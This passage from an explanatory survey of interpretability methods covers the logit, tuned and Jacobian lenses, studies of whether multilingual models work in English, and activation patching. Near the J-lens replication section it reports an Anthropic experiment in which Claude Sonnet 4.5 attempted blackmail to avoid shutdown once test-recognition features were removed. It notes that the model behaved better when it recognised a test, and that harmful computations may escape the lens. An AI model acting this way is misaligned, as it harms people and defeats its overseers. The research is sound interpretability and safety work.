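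Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts each translator to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct. Belrose and colleagues argue that this target does not reward translators for learning more than the model has learned, which is a risk when probes are trained on correct labels. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training all the translators for a model took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

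The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it had lower *perplexity* throughout the Pythia family and on GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A translator trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, but it worked worse on layers whose hidden states varied in less similar ways, as expected if the coordinates mostly change gradually.

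A trained map might still rely on signals that the model doesn't use, like the probes in the earlier sections. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the direction in the hidden state whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed each of these directions from the model's hidden states and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, though some affected the model much more than the lens.

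In a further test on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues compared the kind of change as well as its size. When they replaced the hidden state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text, the lens's output and the model's output tended to shift toward similar tokens. The agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and it increased in later layers.

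These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads directions the model uses, which few probing studies have tried to show. They are less surprising for late layers. The hidden state is a term in the final sum, so removing a direction from it changes the output directly unless a later block compensates. The tests also average over many texts, so they do not show that when the lens reads a particular word at a particular layer, the model is using that word as a step toward its answer.

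### What would the model output now, and what is it computing?

Researchers sometimes use a lens only to find out what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. A lens suits this purpose because applying it is one way of stopping the model early. Halawi and colleagues tried this with prompts whose worked examples contained wrong answers, and predictions from earlier layers were often less affected by them than the final prediction was. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. In all three, accuracy peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

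The answer depends on how one stops it, though. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied Huginn-3.5B, a transformer that runs its text through the same four blocks many times and then through two closing blocks, called the coda. They read its hidden states during simple arithmetic both with the logit lens and by running the coda first. These are the top five tokens for two of the states:

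| Hidden state | Logit lens | Through the coda |
|---|---|---|
| After the fourth repeated block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |
| After the first repeated block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |

The fourth block's output normally goes to the coda, so for that state the digits are what the model would predict if the loop ended there. Someone who had only the logit lens might mistakenly conclude that the model loses information about numbers in that block.

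A lens that predicts the final answer more accurately can make it harder to tell what the model has computed so far. The tuned lens learns to predict that answer from $h_l$, and its matrix may undo a change of coordinates or may do some of the computation left to later layers. Merullo and colleagues' linear map from countries to their capitals shows that one matrix can do such a step. If a layer contained only Texas, and later layers looked up the capital with a similar map, the tuned lens could in principle learn the same map and display "Austin" before the model had computed it.

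A lens can still suggest where to look for an intermediate result. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations from one entity to the next, much like going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In one of their models, the logit lens recovered the current entity with perfect accuracy at the position where the model gives its answer, even for inputs of length 15, although training had stopped at 12. When they replaced the state at that position with one from another chain, the model applied its own next relation to the entity from the other chain, as expected if it was using the entity that the lens had recovered. Liang and colleagues had the advantage of knowing every correct intermediate answer in advance. They also found that such models could reach the right answer through shortcuts, without representing every intermediate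 step.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on Llama 2, a 2023 model family whose training data was 89.7% English. One task gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English was more probable than Chinese from about layer 41 to layer 70. They note that the tuned lens would have been unsuitable because training it to match the final Chinese word would "optimize away" the English stage they wanted to detect.

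It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates French into English and then English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues think it more likely that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, and that these concepts happen to lie closer to English words. A small example shows how the lens could then read English from a state that contains no information about language. Let the first coordinate measure how strongly the state represents a flower, and let the second be negative for English and positive for Chinese:

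$$\text{flower} = (0.9, -0.4), \qquad \text{花} = (0.6, 0.8)$$

The state $(1, 0)$ has a language coordinate of 0, yet it scores 0.9 for "flower" and 0.6 for "花". If a later layer adds $(0, 1)$, the scores become 0.5 and 1.4, and the model outputs Chinese. Wendler and colleagues also found that the middle-layer states were only weakly aligned with any vocabulary vectors, so most of their content had little effect on the lens's scores.

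*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) proposes that the unembedding matrix might favour English. This would explain why models writing in Chinese or Spanish went back to English when researchers removed the direction for that language. If so, some of the English in the logit lens's output comes from the unembedding matrix, which the lens uses.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) found in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* that different readouts give different results about the language of the same hidden states. They compared the two lenses with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. It fits a cluster to the hidden states for each language, then determines which cluster a new state belongs to. In the later layers, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. The gap between the logit lens and the clusters was especially large for moderately multilingual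 models such as Llama 3.1. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, but it would probably do so whatever language the model worked in, for the reason Wendler and colleagues gave.

Interventions have narrowed the possibilities. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt that asked for "lemon" in Chinese, and replaced the state at the last position with one from a prompt that asked for "book" in Italian. The result depended on the layer:

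| Layer of the replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language therefore reaches the last position before the concept does, and one can change the language without changing the concept. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several input languages. The model translated better from the average than from a single state, which would be odd if each language had its own incompatible version of the concept. They conclude that the concepts are language-neutral, but averaging would also work in a model that first turned every input into English, since that model would have a shared format too.

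Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared format is centred on English. They generated sentences in four other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens at intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B but 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on many more languages. In Aya and Llama 3.1 70B, it appeared often for nouns and verbs but seldom for articles and prepositions. They also steered the models toward topics such as animals. When the output was not English, vectors computed from English sentences still worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. Steering does not involve the lens, so this result is harder to dismiss as an effect of the readout. It could still mean only that the models represent topics more cleanly when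 they read English.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for the same stages in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They copied the last-position state from a translation that the model did well into one it did badly. When the good translation was into English, copying at layer 16 switched the output to English, whether the state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. Copying transferred content one layer later. On multiple-choice questions about a text, copying the state from a correctly answered version of the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while states from other questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Languages other than English became fixed only around layer 24.

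Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layer 16 a default for English. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch alone shows only that an instruction to write English is in place by then. The evidence for a default is that other languages appear later, along with logit-lens readings. Together, these studies suggest that models are unlikely to translate literally into English and back, since language and content can vary separately. The studies don't settle how closely the shared concepts are tied to English, which probably differs between models.

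### When the lens shows no relevant word

A lens can only return tokens, but many words are longer than one token, and some ideas take a whole sentence to express. To detect "nuage", the French for cloud, Dumas and colleagues had to track its first token, "nu", which could also begin other words. All the Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues selected were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were. They suspect that the detour through English is longer when the model has no single token for the target word.

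The logit lens has a different problem in early layers. In the first half of Llama 2, its distribution had an entropy of around 14 bits, close to the roughly 15 bits of a uniform choice among all 32,000 tokens, so it hardly favoured any token. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers are still assembling tokens into words and larger units. Their states would therefore not yet be about the next token, but the lens can only read them as predictions of it.

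Even in later layers, a state holds information that the model uses but does not output, such as what attention heads use to find the right earlier word. This is unusually visible in Oskin's models because he designed their MLP units to respond clearly to particular inputs. About 78% of the units' inputs worked as clear detectors, but only about half decoded to a recognisable category of words. Those that didn't tended to stand for abstract concepts. Other researchers have found vectors that make a model perform a task, although no lens turns them into words describing it.

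So when the lens shows no "Texas" on the Dallas prompt, the model may still have worked out the state. The information may be at another position, or in a form that does not resemble the word. Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on 67 problems such as $2 \times 3 + 1$, looking for the intermediate result, 6, to become prominent before the final answer, 7. It did not, but they concluded only that they had found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, and suggested using activation patching to look further.

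A "Texas" reading would not prove that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, either. Related words often have similar vectors in $W_U$, so a state that already points toward "Austin" may also give "Texas" a high score, even if the model went straight from Dallas to Austin.

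## Does the Jacobian lens bring word readouts closer to causes?

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final answer, so it can show that answer too early. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, also applies a matrix to the hidden state before the unembedding, but that matrix is calculated from the model's derivatives rather than trained to predict anything. These derivatives measure how much later states change when an earlier state changes slightly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), running most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

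### Averaging the effect of a small push

Suppose a researcher adds a very small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state $h_l^t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. To a first approximation, the shift at $t'$ is $\delta$ multiplied by the matrix $\partial h_L^{t'} / \partial h_l^t$, called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$th number of the later state per unit of change in the $j$th number of the earlier one. The J-lens averages these matrices over positions and prompts and then applies the usual final steps:

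$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_L^{t'}}{\partial h_l^t}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the earlier example where the remaining layers rotate every state by 90 degrees, the derivative is the same rotation. The J-lens therefore decodes the state $(0, 1)$ as "fish", which matches the model's output, and it needs no training to do so.

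The average matters because a derivative on one prompt mixes what a hidden state generally stands for with how the model uses it on that prompt. On the Dallas prompt, a push toward Texas would probably make "Austin" more likely, since the correct completion is a capital. In other texts, it might make "Houston" or "ranch" more likely. In most of these cases, the push should also make the word "Texas" more likely to appear, either immediately or later, and averaging is meant to keep this shared effect.

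Apart from a scale factor, a token's score is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of $W_U J_l$, which Gurnee and colleagues call the token's *J-lens vector*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, on average over contexts, a small steering push along this vector raises the token's score more than a push of the same length in any other direction.

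Gurnee and colleagues compute the matrices with backward passes, the procedure used to calculate gradients during training. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to every internal value.

1. Run the model on a sequence of 128 tokens and store its hidden states.
2. Pick entry $i$ of the final state, add it up over all positions, and run a backward pass from the total.
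3. At each layer, average the resulting gradients over positions. This gives row $i$ of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat for all $d$ entries, then average the matrices over 1,000 sequences of text similar to the model's pretraining data.

Step 2 adds up the effects on later positions, while the formula averages them. For sequences of equal length, this difference only multiplies $J_l$ by a constant, which the normalisation removes. The lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. With $d$ in the thousands, the full recipe takes millions of backward passes, but a lens computed from only ten sequences did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens in the paper's tests.

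### Why a derivative differs from a regression

The derivative leaves out information in the hidden state that the later layers don't use. For example, let the final value be $y = m + u$, where $m$ and $u$ vary independently. The hidden state at our position holds $m$ and $c$, a copy of $u$. The later layers take $m$ from this state, but they get $u$ from another position through attention and never use $c$.

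A regression that predicts $y$ from the state $(m, c)$ has weights $(1, 1)$, and its predictions are always right because $c$ equals $u$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to the state is $(1, 0)$, because changing $c$ changes nothing downstream. If $m = 1$ and $u = c = 3$, the regression correctly predicts that $y$ is 4, while the dot product of the derivative and the state is 1, which is the state's contribution to $y$. If a researcher then sets $c$ to 10, the regression predicts 11, but $y$ is still 4.

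Although the regression predicts better here, the derivative is a better guide to what the state does. The tuned lens is also trained to predict, though by minimising KL divergence rather than squared error, so its training also favours using $c$.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation of why the tuned lens skips to the answer. His explanation appears in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited. He writes that a regression predicts what the model will probably represent at the last layer, given that it represents basketball now. The best prediction includes associated ideas that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to say if basketball were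 present slightly more strongly. A change that small is too weak to switch on the later nonlinear processing that would produce those associations.

The small size of the push cannot be the whole explanation, though. If the later layers applied a linear map from U.S. states to their capitals in every context, the derivative would include that map, and the J-lens would produce "Austin" from a hidden state that represented only Texas. Averaging over prompts helps prevent this, because in most texts that mention Texas, predicting the next words doesn't require its capital.

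There is also a case in which the two methods agree exactly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a theorem of Charles Stein to the J-lens. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and the output is a function $f$ of the hidden state alone, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

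and the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression. Take $f(h) = h^3$ for a single number $h$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, the average derivative $3h^2$ is 3, and the regression slope is also 3. If $h$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, the derivative is still 3, but $h^3 = h$, so the regression slope is 1.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian, and in a transformer the output also depends on the states at other positions. The case with $m$ and $u$ breaks the second condition, so its two answers differ even when both variables are Gaussian. Yan and colleagues calculated the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states in Qwen3-8B and found that both shrink closer to the output. That would help explain why the J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

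An average derivative can also miss a variable that the model uses all the time. If a direction raises the score of "cat" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes work by Ostrow and colleagues, who found that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. Yan and colleagues report that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the derivatives' magnitude. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they built it from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives, so averaging over all positions is probably not the best choice.

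### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts where they knew which hidden concept the model should compute before answering. For one two-step question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward.

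They then built six sets of such prompts: two-step factual questions, associations, translation, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. Each hidden concept was a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. They applied each lens at one position per prompt, chosen beforehand, and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. To get one score per lens, they varied $k$ and took the area under the curve.

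The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for factual questions and associations but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and couplets. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that forecasts the next token shows little else.

Part of the J-lens's advantage comes from including effects on later positions. Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model seems to look up many facts about the man before the rest of the sentence shows which are relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word there but a likely word a little later. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the derivatives to the same position, the scores were only slightly better than the logit lens's. Nanda notes that these scores may hide an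 improvement in earlier layers, since a lens gets full credit even if it finds the concept only in a late layer.

The order is reversed by the tuned lens's own standard, which is how closely a lens matches the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens matches it best at every layer, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. We should expect this if the J-lens leaves out predictive information that the state does not itself pass on, as with $c$ above. A poor match is not a merit in itself, because a lens that returned random words would also match poorly, but the recovery scores make this explanation credible.

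None of the lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the model. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely because of its constant term $b_l$, which is the same for every input.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens assigns to a concept. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the hidden concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's vector. Some of this difference is expected, because the J-lens method selects directions for their average effect on the output. Swapping one concept for another is a more demanding test, and J-lens vectors also did better on it in all three Claude models the researchers tried.

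### Swapping the spider for an ant

To exchange a concept $s$ for a concept $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and work out how much of each the hidden state contains:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the coefficients of the combination of the two vectors closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Suppose that $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.3, 0.4, 2)$. The state contains 3 units of $v_s$ and 0.5 of $v_t$, so $c = (3, 0.5)$. Swapping these amounts changes the state to $(2.3, 2.4, 2)$. The third entry stays the same because both vectors are zero there. The dot product of $h$ with $v_t$ is 2.3 rather than 0.5, mainly because the two vectors overlap.

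Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model answered 6. They also tested swaps on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's first choice became the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

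The animal swap might work only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", so that exchanging the animals also exchanges some of the numbers. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps at different depths and found that swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier.

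Nanda considers a related possibility for questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The model might add a general "Frenchness" to a direction for capital cities, much like the separate boosts for Texas and capitals in the Dallas example. He thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the country in the middle layers had a larger effect than swapping the answer there. If the explanation were right, the two swaps should work about equally well.

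The same vector can also affect the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the appropriate new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the swap. The model may represent small numbers in some other form, or it may not use the vectors for number words when it calculates.

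### How much of a concept is in the J-space?

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* more narrowly, as the set of positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a typical hidden state accounts for less than 10% of the variance. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but whether the comparison is relevant to consciousness in models is disputed.

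To find out whether this small part matters more than the rest, the researchers needed concept vectors that did not come from the J-lens. They recorded the hidden state after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Using one part or the other, scaled to equal size, they tried to change the model's choice to a different sport.

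A repeat of the experiment used two-step questions. Each concept vector was an average over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways, and the J-space part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
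| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value in every layer | 0% | 6% |

The naming result is less surprising, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make a model say particular words. In the two-step questions, the model never says the swapped concept, only something that follows from it, yet the J-space part still accounts for most of the swap's effect.

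However, the remainder still changed 28% of the answers. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the J-space part from changing in later layers. Those layers had apparently used the remainder to write the new concept back into the J-space. Similarly, BERT's later layers made part of speech decodable again after Elazar and colleagues had erased it.

### A word can appear in the lens without being used

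One experiment shows why a J-lens reading still has to be tested with an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often across the tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

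Continuing the passage requires information about its language, but for this task the model does not get that information from the direction that the J-lens reads. "Spanish" in the lens is therefore evidence of a variable that the model can use, but whether the model uses it depends on the task.

The J-lens can also miss computations that affect the output. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers there did not move the line break. When asked how long a line was, it gave a count, numbers appeared at many positions, and the same kind of swap changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues call computations that bypass the J-space "automatic", but they cannot predict which ones will. A harmful behaviour that a model has performed often enough might bypass it too, so an unremarkable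 reading does not rule out a problem.

The J-lens's output format also limits what it can show. Like the other lenses, it shows only part of longer words, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". It also returns a list of words without the relations between them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any indication of how the model connects them. At some positions the top words make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these words are noise or real content they fail to recognise. They also do not know whether the early layers contain nothing to put into words or the lens cannot read what is there.

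They tried to extend the method to longer words. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the end of passages that it would naturally continue, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for the covariance of the states. This "template lens" found longer intermediate words that the J-lens missed, and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in the hidden states changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped the intermediate word and showed the answer. The template lens relies on correlations, so this is consistent with the explanation that the J-lens skips less because it uses derivatives.

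*U-Space* (2026) describes the R-Lens, a different modification by Blank and colleagues. It changes the backward pass so that errors accumulate less, and it gives cleaner readouts from earlier layers.

### What Nanda could replicate

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used an advance draft of the paper to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, from 25 sequences of 128 tokens. A version for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, computed from four sequences, took only about an hour on eight GPUs.

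Their results on the 27-billion-parameter model were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Translation and misspelled words | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda attributes to allowing only one correct word |
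| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhyming couplets and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-step questions matter most for a causal reading of the lens. The evidence that Claude had used an intermediate concept was that swapping this concept had an effect that swapping the answer did not. Qwen did not show this difference. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors have a simple linear relationship. If so, the alternative explanation that he found unlikely in Claude may be correct for some of the questions he gave to Qwen. He thinks the failures on couplets and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

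Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models keep intermediate variables in some shared format and that the J-lens gives useful, approximate access to it. He expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and would use it more to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour than to confirm them. He also expects errors to matter more for interventions than for readings. A slightly wrong vector removes only part of a concept, and a researcher who strengthens the intervention to compensate also strengthens the effect of the vector's incorrect part.

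His doubts about one of Anthropic's safety experiments show that an intervention can have a causal effect and still be hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 was given a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens. Without the intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for about 30 such words, it attempted blackmail in 13, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

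They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding words, which affects everything it writes afterward. He still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail before the edit, even in runs where it did not mention a test. One could separate the two explanations by banning the same words from the output without editing the hidden states, and comparing how often the model attempts blackmail.

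### Variables without the steps between them

The J-lens is built from causal derivatives, but its reading does not establish what a hidden state does on a particular prompt. The matrix $J_l$ records the average effect of small changes over other texts. The lens multiplies this matrix by the prompt's whole hidden state, which is not a small change and may belong to an unusual context. The reading therefore describes what such a state tends to make the model say, while the swap experiments test what the state does on this prompt.

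Even a successful swap identifies a variable but not the procedure that uses it. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. In the J-lens ranking, 21 reaches the top first, 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching, which does not depend on the lens, showed that the same depths mattered for the computation.

This is good evidence that the model works out 21 and then 42. But the model might get from 21 to 42 by adding 21 to itself, handling the digits separately, or recalling the product, and the lens would show the same two numbers each time. Nanda therefore classes the J-lens as a method for finding variables, not algorithms. To learn how the model turns 21 into 42, a researcher has to find the attention heads and MLPs that read the first number and write the second.

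## How does causal circuit analysis find the parts that produce an answer?

Researchers use *causal circuit analysis* to look for the attention heads and MLPs that turn one intermediate result into the next. They change these parts, usually one at a time, and measure the effect on the answer. Their basic tool is activation patching.

### Replacing one value at a time

To find where a model handles the city in the Dallas prompt, a researcher could take five steps:

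1. Choose a clean prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and an altered prompt that differs in one respect, such as "Oakland" instead of "Dallas".
2. Choose a metric. The usual one is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".
3. Run the model on both prompts and save the internal values. Suppose that the metric is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the altered one.
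4. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one value, such as the hidden state at the city's name after layer 10, with the saved value from the clean run. Suppose that the metric rises to 2.0.
5. Divide this rise by the gap between the two prompts:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{clean} - \text{altered}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.75$$

The patch has recovered three quarters of the effect of changing the city. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how language models count letters. It keeps only pairs of prompts whose metrics differ by more than 0.5, because dividing by a tiny difference would turn noise into large scores.

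The scores for different layers do not add up to one. Patching the starting vector at the city's name makes the whole run identical to the clean run, so the score is 1. Patching the same position after the last layer gives a score of 0, because no later block can carry the change to "is". The scores at "is" go from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The layers where the effect moves from one position to the other show where attention copies the relevant information.

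The choice of altered prompt determines what a patch can find. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so a head that only detects the word "capital" has the same output on both, and patching it changes nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language. Setting a head's output to zero removes all the information it carries, so this form of ablation cannot separate landmark from language.

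Patching can also compare two replies to the same prompt, instead of two questions with different answers. *reward-lens* (2026) does this with reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, by pairing a preferred reply with a less preferred one. But the two replies usually differ in many ways, so a large effect could come from any of these differences.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other metrics, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). A head that raises "Austin" and "Sacramento" equally leaves the difference unchanged, and since blocks add to the residual stream, each direct contribution shifts it by roughly a fixed amount. The shift in a probability depends more on its starting value. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. However, a patch can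 raise the logit difference just by breaking the model. In our example, a patch that made both logits equal would move the difference from −1.0 to 0 and score 0.25. Detecting this requires looking at the two logits separately.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching a clean value into the altered run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that value is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Noising, their term for patching an altered value into the clean run, tests whether the original value was *necessary* to keep the answer. They stress that the two procedures can give very different results.

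Suppose that the answer depends on two heads, A and B, that work in parallel:

| The answer requires | Restoring A alone in the altered run | Replacing A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either A or B | Restores the answer | No effect |

A researcher who used only one direction would miss both heads in one of the two cases.

The parts that are "sufficient" to restore an answer form a cross-section of the circuit and may leave out everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because its saved value already depends on what the head did in the clean run.

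### From gender bias to the Space Needle

Causal circuit analysis takes its logic from *causal mediation analysis*, which divides an effect according to the route it takes. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a model's heads and neurons as mediators, the role aspirin plays in this example. They chose the method partly because probes do not connect what a state contains to what the model predicts.

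GPT-2, for example, continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the *total effect* of changing the word as the proportional change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. They measured the *indirect effect* through one neuron by activation patching, which meant keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the neuron the value it would have had with "man". To measure the *direct effect*, they changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without a change, which a drug trial cannot do with the same patient.

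Researchers tested attention heads by changing "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten selected heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. This encouraged hope that a small part of a model might explain a behaviour.

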